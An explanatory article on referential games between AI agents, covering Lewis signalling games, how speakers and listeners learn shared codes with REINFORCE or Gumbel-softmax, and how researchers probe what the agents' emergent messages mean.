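# Referential games between AI agents: how speakers and listeners learn to refer to images, and what happens when they see or speak differently

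## What a referential game is and how listeners can differ

A referential game is a two-player game in which a speaker sends a message to get a listener to pick a particular object out of several. For example, a round might have four images: a giraffe, a zebra, a black-and-white cow and a fire hydrant. The speaker knows that the giraffe is the target and sends a message such as "long neck". The listener reads the message and chooses one of the images, which it sees in a shuffled order so that "the first one" would not help. Both players score a point if the listener chooses the giraffe, and neither does otherwise. The four images together are the candidates, and the three wrong ones are the distractors. Accuracy is the share of rounds in which the listener picks the target. Random guessing among *k* candidates gives an accuracy of 1/*k*, here 25%.

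The players can be people but are mostly computer programs, called agents, and their messages need not be in English. Many agents start with meaningless symbols and learn to use them consistently because doing so earns points. The resulting mapping between messages and images is the pair's or group's code, and emergent communication is the study of codes that arise this way. *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024) reviews 181 papers from the field and lists more of them under referential games than under any other kind of game.

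### Lewis's signalling game

The philosopher David Lewis introduced the game in 1969 to address a puzzle about language. Words seem to get their meanings by convention, and conventions look like agreements, but people without a language could not have discussed and agreed on one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) quotes Bertrand Russell making this point. He could hardly suppose that "a parliament of hitherto speechless elders" had agreed on what to call a cow.

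Lewis replied in *Convention* that a convention doesn't require an agreement. Suppose a telephone call is cut off. Both people want to be reconnected, which happens only if one calls and the other waits, and neither much minds who calls. "The original caller calls back" is an equilibrium, meaning that neither person could do better by changing only their own choice. "The other person calls back" is also an equilibrium. People can settle into either habit without ever discussing it, and Lewis thought that the conventions of language were of this sort.

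In the signalling game, as Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues (2009), in *Evolutionary dynamics of Lewis signaling games*, set it out, nature picks one of *N* equally likely states of the world. The speaker sees the state and sends one of *N* signals. The listener sees only the signal and chooses one of *N* acts. Each state has exactly one right act, and both players get 1 if the listener does it and 0 if not. (Their interests never conflict, so neither has a reason to mislead the other.)

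With two states, each player has four possible strategies, and these are the average payoffs:

| Speaker's strategy | Listener: act 1 on signal 1, act 2 on signal 2 | Listener: act 2 on signal 1, act 1 on signal 2 | Listener: always act 1 | Listener: always act 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal 1 in state 1, signal 2 in state 2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Signal 2 in state 1, signal 1 in state 2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
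| Always signal 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always signal 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Lewis called the two cells with a 1 signalling systems. They are equally good, and nothing about signal 1 suits it to state 1, so its meaning is conventional. The four cells at the bottom right are pooling equilibria, in which the speaker ignores the state, the listener ignores the signal, and they are right half the time by chance. Neither player can improve this result alone. For example, a speaker who starts sending informative signals gains nothing while the listener ignores them.

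With three states, there is also a partial pooling equilibrium, which falls between full pooling and a signalling system. Suppose the speaker sends signal 1 in both state 1 and state 2, and uses signals 2 and 3 interchangeably for state 3. The listener does act 3 on hearing signal 2 or 3, and guesses between acts 1 and 2 on hearing signal 1. State 3 comes up a third of the time, and the listener always gets it right. The listener gets the other two states right half the time, so the payoff is 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, compared with 1/3 for full pooling and 1 for a signalling system. Again, neither player can do better by changing alone, although they waste a signal by using two for state 3.

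Players sometimes get stuck in partial pooling. When Huttegger and colleagues simulated populations playing the three-state game, with successful strategies spreading, about 4.7% of random starting points led to partial pooling and the rest led to signalling systems. In *David Lewis in the Lab*, Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues (2015) had students play for money. Small groups quickly settled on conventions in the two-state game, but clear meanings were less likely to arise with three states, or when one state was more common than the other. Skyrms shows in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games* that if state 1 comes up 90% of the time, a listener that always does act 1 scores 0.9 on average without any communication. A high score is therefore evidence of communication only when it exceeds the best score the listener could get without the message.

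### How much a message narrows the choice

In an image game, Lewis's state is the target, his signal is the message, and his act is the choice of an image. Lewis's listener chooses among all *N* acts every time, whereas a listener in an image game chooses among only that round's few candidates, so the message can be less specific. "Long neck" is true of many animals but of only one image in the opening example.

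Suppose a message is true of *m* of the candidates, including the target, and the listener understands it. The listener can strike out the others. Nothing in the message separates the *m* that are left, so it picks one of them at random and is right with probability 1/*m*. In the opening example "long neck" gives 1, "patches" (giraffe and cow) gives 1/2, and "animal" gives 1/3. Accuracy over many rounds is the average of 1/*m*. If a message fits a share *p* of all images, and the distractors come at random, that average works out as

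$$\frac{1-(1-p)^k}{kp}$$

which can be surprisingly high for a vague code. Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues (2018), in *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input*, trained a speaker and a listener on 363 concepts, each one a list of attributes such as having a tail, with five candidates per round. When messages could be at most two symbols long, the speaker used only 31 different messages, so that each had to cover between eleven and twelve concepts. Accuracy was 92% all the same. The formula accounts for it: if 31 messages divide the concepts evenly, a random distractor shares the target's message about 3% of the time, and accuracy should come to about 94%. Lazaridou and her colleagues liken the result to partial pooling. With messages of up to ten symbols the speaker used 355 of them, and accuracy rose to 98.5%.

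The 1/*m* rule assumes a listener that takes messages literally. *Bayesian Statistical Modeling with Predictors from LLMs* (2024) describes a game in which "blue" is true of both a blue square and a blue circle, while "circle" is true of the circle alone. A listener that hears "blue" and thinks about the speaker can reason that anyone who meant the circle would have said "circle", so it can choose the square and be right more than 1/2 of the time.

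### Choices in the design of a game

Researchers have built many variants of the referential game, and results from one may not hold in another. *ReferentialGym* (Denamganaï and Walker, 2020) sorts the variants by their features, starting with whether the speaker sees the distractors.

What a speaker's message must convey depends on whether the speaker sees the distractors, the images other than the target. In the game in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, 2016), both agents saw the same two photographs, taken from 463 concepts, and the speaker sent a single symbol. One type of speaker reached 99% accuracy using only two symbols in total. This is possible because a speaker that sees both pictures can use one symbol for, say, "the brighter of the two" and the other for "the darker". With two symbols, a speaker that saw only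 the target could reach about 75% at best. Denamganaï (2026) points out in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that such a speaker cannot tailor its message to the distractors, so the message has to work against any distractors that might appear.

A message needs more detail when the distractors are similar to the target. In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) trained agents on photographs with different kinds of distractors. If the target was a giraffe, a random distractor might be a fire hydrant, one from the same broad group might be a cow, and one from the same category would be another giraffe. With ten candidates, accuracy was 80.2% with random distractors, 77.4% within the broad group and 70.5% within the category. With two candidates, the gap between random and same-category distractors was much smaller (96.9%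 against 93.6%), so an accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing the number of candidates and how they were chosen. Distractors also affect which things share a message. In the 2018 experiments of Lazaridou and colleagues, similar things tended to share a message when distractors were random. They did so less when the distractors were things that occur together in real scenes, such as a sheep beside a goat, because the agents then had to tell them apart.

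In some games the listener has no candidates and must reconstruct the target from the message. *Context-dependent communication under environmental constraints* (2023) calls this a reconstruction game, and uses "discrimination game" for one where the listener picks the target from a set of candidates. Discrimination is easier in one way, since the candidates rule out most wrong answers before the message arrives. But it can also be stricter, because a reconstruction score rewards getting close to the target without testing whether the message would rule out a similar alternative.

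Finally, listeners differ in whether they can reply. In the basic game, the listener gets one message and must act on it. Denamganaï and Walker note that it then cannot clear up an ambiguous message, whereas in games with several rounds it can send a message back, in effect a question, before it chooses. Players can also learn from one round to the next. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026), agents drawn from a population take turns as speaker and listener, and after a failure the listener finds out which object was the target.

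### What the agents see with

Most of these agents are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes the parameters step by step so that the network does better by some measure, such as points in the game.

A photograph enters the program as a grid of colour values, which makes it hard to compare what different images show. A visual encoder is a network that turns this grid into a list of numbers, ideally so that images with similar content get similar lists. In the 2016 game of Lazaridou and colleagues, the list had 1,000 or 4,096 entries, depending on the version. That encoder was pretrained, meaning it had already been trained on another task, sorting photographs into categories, before the game began. A frozen network is one whose parameters stay fixed while the agents train. Agents with a frozen encoder can learn what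 to say about an image, but the encoder keeps producing the same list of numbers for it.

*EmCom-Diffusion* (2026) uses a typical setup. Speaker and listener both use a frozen copy of DINOv2, a pretrained visual encoder. The speaker sends eight symbols from a vocabulary of 256. The listener turns the message into a list of numbers, does the same for each of 128 candidates, and picks the candidate whose list is most similar to the message's. Guessing would succeed less than 1% of the time. Other agents already know a language before the game starts. A vision-language model, for example, is pretrained to relate images and text, so it can play in English from the first round. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gets such models to vary their language by prompting alone.

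Although the game is artificial, it is a convenient testbed because the experimenter knows the target and can score every round without understanding the messages. Levy and colleagues' agents exchanged strings of six symbols from a vocabulary of 64, which no human can read directly, but the agents' accuracy is known to within a few points. An experimenter can also change one thing about the listener, keep everything else the same, and measure how the score changes.

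### How listeners differ

In many experiments, the designers make the listener as similar to the speaker as they can. Levy and colleagues, for example, had both agents share one visual encoder to minimise differences in perception. Agents from different makers, or a machine and a person, will not match as closely. Listener asymmetry is any difference between speaker and listener in senses, viewpoint, concepts or language that affects what a message conveys.

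A speaker and listener can differ in their senses, meaning that they receive different kinds of input. Denamganaï and Walker describe a game by Evtimova and colleagues in which one agent sees pictures while the other reads descriptions. Two agents that both see pictures but use different visual encoders have the same problem to a lesser degree.

Agents differ in viewpoint when they see different parts or sides of the world. Lazaridou and colleagues tried a version of their 2016 game in which the speaker might see a Chihuahua and the listener a Boston Terrier, with "dog" as the target for both. Descriptions like "the brighter of the two" don't work here, because the brightness of one agent's photograph doesn't predict the brightness of the other's. Success fell from 99% to 92% in one setting and 98% in another for the speakers that had managed with two symbols, but stayed at 100% for a second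 type of speaker, which used more symbols. People allow for such differences without being told to. In *The division of labor in communication* (2018), pairs of people looked at a display, parts of which could be hidden from the speaker. When the target was the only star in view, "star" was enough. When parts of the display were hidden, speakers more often added the star's colour, and much more often its texture, in case the listener could see another star. In the rule above, *m* was 1 for the speaker but might have been 2 for the listener. Listeners chose wrongly in only 2.5% of rounds.

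Listeners can also differ in how well they understand concepts. In *Modeling Conceptual Understanding in Image Reference Games*, Corona, Alaniz and Akata (2019) built a population of listeners that understand some visual attributes well and others badly. A listener with a poor understanding of "red" may be able to tell a fire truck from water but not the red of a tomato from the red of a cherry. The simulated listener compares how strongly the named attribute shows in two images, and guesses if the difference is below a threshold that varies by listener and attribute.

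Lewis's table already contains one kind of difference, a difference in language. Two pairs of players may each reach a perfect signalling system but give the signals opposite meanings. If the speaker from one pair plays with the listener from the other, the payoff is 0, which is worse than not communicating. With *N* states there are *N*! signalling systems (six for three states). If two pairs have each settled on one at random, a mixed team will succeed on average in 1/*N* of rounds, the same as guessing, even though each agent communicates perfectly with its original partner.

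According to Corona and colleagues, a listener that chooses wrongly may have misunderstood the game, the words, or the concept behind the words. A listener that thinks it should find the odd one out has misunderstood the game. One that takes "long neck" to mean "striped" has misunderstood the words. One that knows what "long neck" means but can't make out necks in photographs lacks the concept. The researchers wanted to study only the last problem, so they assumed that every listener plays by the same rules and receives the name of the attribute without error.

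Outside such a set-up, the score alone can't separate the causes. With four candidates, an accuracy of 50% could come from messages that fit two images and a listener that always understands them. It could also come from messages that fit only the target and a listener that understands one in three and guesses at the rest (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/2). A more precise speaker would help the first team but not the second. The pattern of errors helps a little, because a listener without the concept tends to fall back to chance, whereas one that has two words swapped repeatedly picks the same wrong image and can score well below chance.

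## How a speaker and a listener learn a shared code from scratch

Two neural networks start a referential game with no shared code. Their parameters are initially random, so the speaker's symbols are unrelated to its images and the listener can only guess. A code develops over many thousands of rounds, as training slightly adjusts both networks after each round or batch of rounds.

### One round of training

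The agents that Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication at Scale*, trained on photographs go through these steps:

1. A frozen visual encoder turns the target into a list of 2,048 numbers.
2. The speaker's network turns that list into a probability for each of 20 symbols and draws one symbol at random according to those probabilities. It then takes that symbol into account in drawing the next, until the message has ten symbols.
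3. The listener's network reads the message and turns it into a list of numbers. It also makes a list for each candidate image, and gives a candidate a higher probability the more its list resembles the message's.
4. The listener picks the candidate with the highest probability. Both agents get a reward of 1 if it is the target and 0 if not, and the listener finds out which image the target was.
5. The training program updates the parameters of both networks.

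Step 2 uses a random draw because a speaker that always sent its most likely symbol would never test whether another worked better. After training, the speaker sends the most likely symbols.

The listener's update is easier than the speaker's. If the listener gave the target a probability of *q*, its loss (the quantity that training is meant to reduce) is −log *q*, which is small when *q* is close to 1. Every step from the message to *q* is smooth arithmetic, so the program can work backwards from the loss and calculate how much a tiny change in each parameter would raise or lower it. These rates of change make up the gradient, and the program moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

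Backpropagation alone can't train the speaker, because a discrete symbol lies between the speaker's parameters and the loss. Suppose the speaker picks the symbol with the highest score. A tiny change in the scores almost always leaves the same symbol on top, so the loss stays the same and the gradient is zero. A slightly bigger change may switch the symbol, and then the loss jumps. Neither case shows how to adjust the parameters. The speaker could send raw numbers instead, but Havrylov and Titov (2017), in *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, object that it could then pack far more into a message than words allow. Most researchers keep the symbols and train the speaker with either REINFORCE or the Gumbel-softmax relaxation.

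### REINFORCE

REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, makes messages more likely if they earned a good reward. Let π(*m*|*x*) be the probability that a speaker with parameters θ sends message *m* for image *x*. After a round with reward *R*, the program moves θ in the direction

$$(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(m\mid x)$$

The second factor is the direction that makes the message just sent more likely. The baseline *b* is an estimate of the usual reward, such as a running average. The update makes a message more likely if its reward was above *b* and less likely if it was below.

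For example, suppose the speaker has two symbols, with scores $z_1$ and $z_2$ that both start at 0. The probability of symbol 1 is

$$p_1=\frac{e^{z_1}}{e^{z_1}+e^{z_2}}$$

which starts at 0.5. The speaker sends symbol 1, the listener picks the target, and the reward is 1. There is no baseline (*b* = 0). The derivative of log $p_1$ is 1 − $p_1$ = 0.5 with respect to $z_1$, and −$p_2$ = −0.5 with respect to $z_2$. With a step size of 1, the new scores are 0.5 and −0.5, so

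$$p_1=\frac{e^{0.5}}{e^{0.5}+e^{-0.5}}\approx 0.73$$

One success has raised the probability of symbol 1 from 50% to 73%, though real experiments use much smaller steps. If the listener had picked the wrong image, the reward would have been 0 and the probability would have stayed at 50%. With a baseline of 0.5, a success would raise the probability to 62% and a failure would lower it to 38%, so the speaker would learn from both. The baseline doesn't change the average update, because the changes it adds for the different symbols cancel out, but a good baseline makes the updates vary less. Chaabouni and colleagues train part of the speaker's network to predict the reward and use the prediction as the baseline.

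REINFORCE's weakness is that it gives the speaker only one number as feedback on each message. A reward of 1 for a ten-symbol message doesn't show which symbols helped, or whether another message would have worked better. Havrylov and Titov allowed up to 14 symbols from a vocabulary of 10,000, which makes about 10<sup>56</sup> possible messages, and a speaker can try only a tiny fraction of them.

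### The Gumbel-softmax relaxation

The alternative is to replace the choice of a symbol with a smooth approximation while the agents train. The program adds random noise to each symbol's log probability, and turns the results into a blend of symbols. The share of symbol *k* in the blend is

$$\tilde w_k=\frac{\exp\left((\log p_k+g_k)/\tau\right)}{\sum_i \exp\left((\log p_i+g_i)/\tau\right)},\qquad g_k=-\log(-\log u_k)$$

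where each $u_k$ is a random number between 0 and 1. This particular noise has a convenient property: the symbol with the largest share is symbol *k* with probability exactly $p_k$, just as in an ordinary random draw. The temperature τ controls how mixed the blend is. Suppose two symbols are equally likely and their noise terms come out as 0.8 and 0.1. At τ = 1 the message is 67% symbol 1 and 33% symbol 2. At τ = 0.1 it is 99.9% symbol 1, and at τ = 5 it is close to an even mixture.

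The blend changes smoothly with the speaker's scores, so the program can calculate a gradient from the listener's loss back to the speaker's parameters. This gradient gives the speaker more information than REINFORCE does, because it shows how the loss would change with a little more or less of every symbol, including those the speaker didn't send.

The listener trains on blends of symbols but must later play with single symbols. Havrylov and Titov found that success could fall by as much as 20% when their agents switched from blends to single symbols. They avoided this with the straight-through version of the method, in which the speaker sends the single symbol with the largest share, and the program uses the blend only to calculate the gradient. This gradient is inexact because it belongs to a message that the speaker never sent. But after the first 400 training updates, it pointed in broadly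 the same direction as an estimate of the true gradient (less than 90 degrees apart) more than 99% of the time.

Training a speaker with Gumbel-softmax requires access to the listener's network, because the gradient passes through it. REINFORCE uses only the reward, so it could also train a speaker whose partner is a person or another company's model.

### How a code takes hold, or fails to

In the worked example, the speaker's update alone doesn't create a code. Suppose the two candidates were images A and B, and A was the target. On hearing symbol 1, the listener gave each image a probability of 0.5, then found out that A was correct. The listener's update uses the same arithmetic as the speaker's. With a step size of 1, the probability it gives to A when it hears symbol 1 rises to 0.73.

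Suppose also that the listener picks images at random according to its probabilities. When A is the target again, symbol 1 succeeds 73% of the time and symbol 2 only 50%, so the speaker's updates tend to favour symbol 1. When B is the target, symbol 1 succeeds only 27% of the time, so the updates favour symbol 2, even though the speaker hasn't used it yet. Each time the speaker follows this pattern, the listener's associations get stronger, which makes the pattern succeed more often. The pair ends up in one of Lewis's signalling systems. If the speaker had happened to send symbol 2 in the first round, the pair would probably have ended up in the other one.

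The same process can stall. For a given target, the average push that REINFORCE gives to the score of symbol 1 works out as

$$p_1p_2(r_1-r_2)$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the average rewards for sending symbol 1 and symbol 2. If the listener ignores messages, the two rewards are equal and the push is zero. If the speaker uses its symbols in the same way for both images, the listener's updates cancel out on average as well. This is a pooling equilibrium, and a pair of untrained agents starts out close to one. Chance can break the tie while both symbols are still in use, as it did in the example. But if the speaker has drifted into sending symbol 1 for everything 99% of the time, $p_1p_2$ is about 25 times smaller than at 50%, and even a listener that has begun to respond will have little effect. Many researchers therefore add an entropy term to the speaker's training, which favours keeping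 the probabilities spread out. Chaabouni and colleagues used one, and so does *Learning to Communicate Across Modalities* (2026), in which the speaker hears a sound and the listener looks for the matching image.

Some pairs fail to learn a shared code. In *Learning to Refer* (Künkele and Dobnik, 2025), the listener had to mark where the target was in a generated scene of coloured solids. Its score was the share of its probability that fell on the right area, and the paper tested 20 combinations of message length and vocabulary size. With two objects in the scene, 17 of the 20 pairs clearly beat a listener that received random messages. With five objects, only 5 did. In scenes of seven to ten objects that differed from the target only in colour, 2 did. A few pairs in the colour scenes did worse than with random messages (34% against 42% in one case), apparently because the messages drew the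 listener's attention to the wrong objects.

The colour result is odd, because a single colour word would have been enough. When Künkele and Dobnik trained the same kind of speaker to produce English descriptions instead, it got every word right in 93% of the colour scenes, so its vision was probably good enough. The learning curves suggest that the pairs had trouble starting a code. They stayed near the score for random messages and then suddenly jumped by 30 or 40 points. Two pairs in the two-object scenes jumped only after 70,000 and 105,000 of the 128,000 games, so some of the failed pairs may have needed more training. All the pairs trained with Gumbel-softmax, which evidently doesn't prevent stalling.

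### From two photographs to a thousand candidates

Early computer simulations of language emergence were mostly hand-crafted. Peters and colleagues date a surge of work with learning agents to 2016–2018. One of the first examples was the two-photograph game of Lazaridou and colleagues, who trained both agents with REINFORCE for 50,000 updates of 32 games each.

The two types of speaker differed only in how their networks combined the two images. The "agnostic" speaker was an ordinary network that received both images as lists of numbers. The "informed" speaker was built to compare the lists entry by entry. It learned faster, reached 100% accuracy and used up to 58 of its 100 symbols. The agnostic speaker used only two symbols, even when it had 100 available. These roughly separated living from non-living things, but that distinction can't tell two animals apart, so the agnostic speaker must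 also have been comparing the pictures in some other way. Two symbols already won nearly every round, so a richer code would have earned little extra reward.

Havrylov and Titov made the game harder by showing the speaker only the target and having the listener find it among 128 photographs of everyday scenes. Messages could be several symbols long. REINFORCE usually took about five times as many updates as straight-through Gumbel-softmax and led to lower success, except when messages were a single symbol long. They suggest that in this easier setting, having updates that are right on average matters more than having less noisy ones. With Gumbel-softmax, the agents learned faster when longer messages were allowed, even though they had far more messages to choose from.

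The agents' code also did better than English captions. The agents succeeded in 95.7% of rounds, whereas a listener that learned from human captions found the right photograph 52.5% of the time when given its caption. The comparison is a little unfair to English, because the people who wrote the captions were describing a photograph, not trying to distinguish it from 127 others.

In both experiments, the agents learned a new code but used image encoders already trained on photographs that people had labelled. *Interpretable agent communication from scratch* (Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni, 2021) trained the encoders from scratch too, using 1.3 million photographs. In each round, the speaker sent one symbol from a vocabulary of 2,048, and the listener had to pick the target from 128 candidates. During training, the program also cropped, recoloured and blurred the images at random, so that the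 speaker and the listener saw different versions of the target. The agents reached 81.5% accuracy on new photographs and 72% on photographs from categories absent in training. If the symbols had divided the images evenly and the agents had made no other mistakes, accuracy would have been about 97% by the formula for vague codes. Most of the errors therefore had some cause other than a shortage of symbols.

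Agents that trained on unaltered images did better, at 91.2%. But when Dessì and colleagues altered the test images as well, these agents fell to 1.9%, barely above the 0.8% expected from guessing, while the agents that had trained on altered images still managed 65.6%. The higher score had come from a code for fine details of the pixels, which worked only as long as both agents saw exactly the same picture. (The same agents could even communicate about images of random noise.)

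Training on altered images also gave the speaker an encoder that is useful for classifying photographs. The game resembles contrastive learning, which trains an encoder without labels by having it match two altered versions of the same image. A simple classifier that used the speaker's encoder put 59.0% of photographs in the right category, close to the 60.6% for SimCLR, a contrastive method designed to train encoders.

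Dessì and colleagues also tried the informed speaker in their larger game. It reached only 31.2%, although it could see all 127 distractors and had a pretrained encoder, so seeing the distractors doesn't guarantee better messages. The networks also differed in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the distractors.

When Chaabouni and colleagues increased the number of candidates to 1,024, training with REINFORCE became unstable. Average accuracy in training was 98.9% with 20 candidates but 76.0% with 1,024, and it varied widely between runs that differed only in their random starting points. Part of the difficulty is that the speaker keeps changing the code while the listener is learning it. To make the speaker's messages change more gradually, the researchers added a penalty for moving too far from a slow-moving average of its own past parameters. Accuracy with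 1,024 candidates rose to 98.3%.

They also trained populations of up to 50 speakers and 50 listeners, pairing them at random. Sharing a code among more agents did not raise accuracy on new photographs, which was 96.1% for single pairs, 95.8% for ten pairs and 95.3% for fifty. On photographs of faces, the populations did about two percentage points better than the average single pair, but fifty pairs did no better than ten. Larger populations improved on these results when their speakers periodically imitated the most successful among them.

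*Drawing with Strangers* (2026) reports a clearer benefit from larger groups, but it tests whether agents can understand sketches from a group they have never met. The larger the groups, the better they understood each other. A sketch can look like the thing it stands for, which helps a stranger interpret it. Chaabouni and colleagues, by contrast, used arbitrary symbols and tested agents with partners from their own population.

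### How distractors and scenes shape the code

Agents learn a better code if they train with more distractors. When Dessì and colleagues tested agents with 127 distractors, accuracy was 7.3% for agents trained with one distractor, 63.2% for those trained with 31, and 81.5% for those trained with 127. Training on the harder game also helped agents play the easier one. When tested with a single distractor and unfamiliar categories, agents trained with 127 distractors scored 99.4%, compared with 87.2% for those trained with one.

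An easy test can hide these differences. Chaabouni and colleagues' agents all scored above 99.7% when choosing among 16 candidates, however many they had trained with. With 1,024 candidates, agents that had trained with 64 scored 87.4%, and those that had trained with 1,024 scored 96.1%. Even this harder test did not show how well a pair would communicate about a different kind of image. When pairs that had learned on general photographs had to communicate about faces, their average accuracy fell from 96% to 37%. Two pairs that had scored within a quarter of a percentage point of each other on the general photographs scored 28% and 68% on faces.

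Making the distractors more similar to the target has a less predictable effect. Guo and colleagues argued in 2021 that it leads to more expressive codes, since the agents have finer distinctions to make. The photograph games of Levy and colleagues only partly support this. Agents used 68% of the available vocabulary when distractors were random and 73% when they came from the same broad group, though the figures varied a lot between runs. When the distractors came from the same category as the target, the agents used only 56%. Levy and colleagues suspect that these agents were signalling simple features such as camera angle, background or object size, which take fewer symbols. They didn't test this directly, but their agents could easily have done it, since both saw the same photograph through the same encoder, and it fits with what Dessì and colleagues found.

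Designers can make such shortcuts less useful by changing which images the agents see. In the main experiments of *Drawing with Strangers*, the speaker and the listener see different images of the target, so details specific to one picture don't help. *CtD* (2026) gives the speaker several targets, for example all the red triangles in a set of shapes. The speaker then has to convey what the targets share and the distractors lack, so identifying one triangle isn't enough.

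## What the agents' messages mean, and to whom

If a listener picks the right image 98% of the time, the speaker's messages must carry information about the images, but the score doesn't show what that information is. A person who notices that one symbol goes with pictures of dogs may conclude that it means "dog", when the agents are using it for grass, or for a pixel pattern no human would notice. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) points out that agents can easily win by turning each image into a hash, a short code that a fixed rule derives from the raw image data. Different photographs almost always get different hashes, so the listener can find the target, but a hash doesn't describe anything in the picture.

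### Looking inside the agents

Bouchacourt and Baroni (*How agents see things*, 2018) examined what agents had learned about the images in Lazaridou and colleagues' two-photograph game. They rebuilt the game with the informed speaker and 100 symbols, and trained 100 pairs of agents that differed only in their random starting points. A frozen encoder turned each photograph into 4,096 numbers, and each agent's own network turned these into a new list of numbers, which was the agent's representation of the photograph.

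The speaker's lists and the listener's lists can't be compared entry by entry, because the fifth number in one is unrelated to the fifth in the other. Bouchacourt and Baroni instead calculated how similar the speaker's lists were for every pair of images, did the same for the listener, and correlated the two sets of similarities. A score of 1 means the agents agree completely about which images are more alike than others. The same method can compare an agent with the encoder.

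The encoder had learned to sort photographs by what they show, so Bouchacourt and Baroni expected the agents to end up close to it as well as to each other. In the 96 pairs that learned the game, the speaker and listener did end up close to each other, with a score of 0.98, but each agent's score with the encoder was only 0.33. In the four pairs that failed, the agents were much further apart (0.39) and had stayed closer to the encoder (0.58 for the speaker and 0.42 for the listener).

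Images of the same concept became less alike between the encoder and the speaker. Their average similarity fell from 1.94 to 0.57 standard deviations above the mean. Two photographs of avocados went from a similarity of 0.82 to −0.27 (the maximum is 1), while a cabin in a field and a telephone went from 0.02 to 0.94. This counts against one innocent explanation, that the agents had come to treat all dogs as the same. They might have done so because the two photographs in a round always showed different concepts, so they never had to tell one dog from another, but images of the same concept would then have become more alike.

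Lazaridou and colleagues designed their second game to encourage messages about concepts by showing the speaker and listener different photographs of the same two concepts. Only 19 of Bouchacourt and Baroni's 100 pairs reached 80% success in it. In those pairs, the agents again agreed with each other (0.90) much more than with the encoder (0.40 and 0.37). The change was milder, though, with similarity within a concept falling only to 1.07 and similarity within broad classes, such as mammals or furniture, rising slightly from 0.61 to 0.75.

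Finally, Bouchacourt and Baroni replaced the encoder's numbers with random noise. An agent that relies on recognising dogs and chairs should be lost, since noise contains neither. These are the success rates of the best pair from each game, where guessing would give 50%:

| Trained on | Same photographs | Different photographs | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different photographs | 98% | 83% | 87% |

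Both pairs of agents did very well on noise. When the researchers swapped the target and the distractor, the speaker's preferred symbol changed for more than 99% of the pairs of noise inputs, which suggests that the speaker was comparing the two inputs rather than describing the target. Bouchacourt and Baroni concluded that the agents don't represent the concepts in the pictures and distinguish images by low-level relations between the images that people can't interpret. They likened this to a "conceptual pact", the private agreement two people may reach in conversation about what to call something.

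This conclusion seems a little too strong for the second game. A pair that succeeds in 83% of rounds while looking at different beavers must be communicating something that photographs of beavers tend to share, even if only brown fur and water. The noise test shows that the agents can win without concepts, but not that they ignore concepts when the images contain them.

When Dessì and colleagues later gave their own agents images of noise, those trained on unaltered photographs succeeded in 43.4% of rounds, or 84.7% if the speaker and listener shared an encoder. Those trained on altered photographs succeeded in 0.8%, exactly the rate expected by chance. Failing on noise doesn't prove that a symbol stands for anything a person would recognise, so the researchers also compared the categories of photographs that shared a symbol. They scored how close two categories were in a dictionary-like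 hierarchy, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.18 for agents trained on altered images and 0.08 for the others. Some symbols were easy to interpret but matched no single English word, such as one for birds on branches and another for dogs indoors.

### Why arbitrary meanings can win

Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024) proved in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* that a code can be optimal for picking the target even if the images that share a message have nothing in common. Suppose 1,000 photographs are split at random into ten equal piles, and both players memorise which pile each photograph is in. The speaker names the target's pile, and the listener must choose between the target and one random distractor. About 10% of the time, both photographs come from the same pile and the listener has to guess. Otherwise it knows the answer, so it is right in about 95%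 of rounds. Equal piles sorted by subject, such as dogs or boats, would give the same result.

In general, if the listener can learn any rule at all and the distractors are random, the score depends only on how often the speaker uses each message. With one distractor, the best code is the one that minimises

$$\sum_m P(m)^2$$

where *P*(*m*) is the probability of message *m*. The sum is the chance that a random distractor has the same message as the target. It is smallest when all messages are equally common, and the content of the images doesn't appear in it.

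Content does matter in a reconstruction game. The listener's best guess is the average of all the images that share the message, and this guess is more accurate when those images are alike. Ben Zion and colleagues proved that, with the same kind of unrestricted listener, every optimal code in this game groups similar images together, provided the speaker can learn such a code.

Real agents can't memorise every photograph. They have to deal with new ones, and this probably pushes them towards giving similar images the same message. In an experiment with pictures of coloured shapes, Ben Zion and colleagues measured how much the images behind each message varied. Agents trained to pick the target had 18% less variance than a random grouping with piles of the same sizes, and agents trained to reconstruct it had 48% less. The first group nevertheless did better at picking the target from 41 candidates,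 by 62% to 32%, so the better players had the less meaningful code. (With handwritten digits the reconstruction agents came out ahead on both counts.)

### Topographic similarity

The most common measure of a code's structure is topographic similarity, which is high when similar things get similar messages. It works like Bouchacourt and Baroni's comparison, with messages in place of one of the agents:

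$$\rho=\operatorname{corr}_{i<j}\big(d(x_i,x_j),\,D(m_i,m_j)\big)$$

Here *d* is the distance between two items, *D* is the distance between their messages, and the correlation runs over all pairs. Consider two codes for four items:

| Item | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | aa | aa |
| Red square | ab | bb |
| Blue circle | ba | ba |
| Blue square | bb | ab |

Here the distance between two items is the number of attributes in which they differ, and the distance between two messages is the number of positions in which they differ. For the six pairs, in order from the top of the table, the distances between items are 1, 1, 2, 2, 1, 1. Code A's messages have the same distances, so its topographic similarity is 1. Code B's distances are 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, which gives −0.5.

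Both codes identify every item, and code B follows a rule. Its second symbol gives the shape, and the item is red if the two symbols match and blue if they don't. A person could learn this rule in a minute, but code B has lower topographic similarity than a typical random code.

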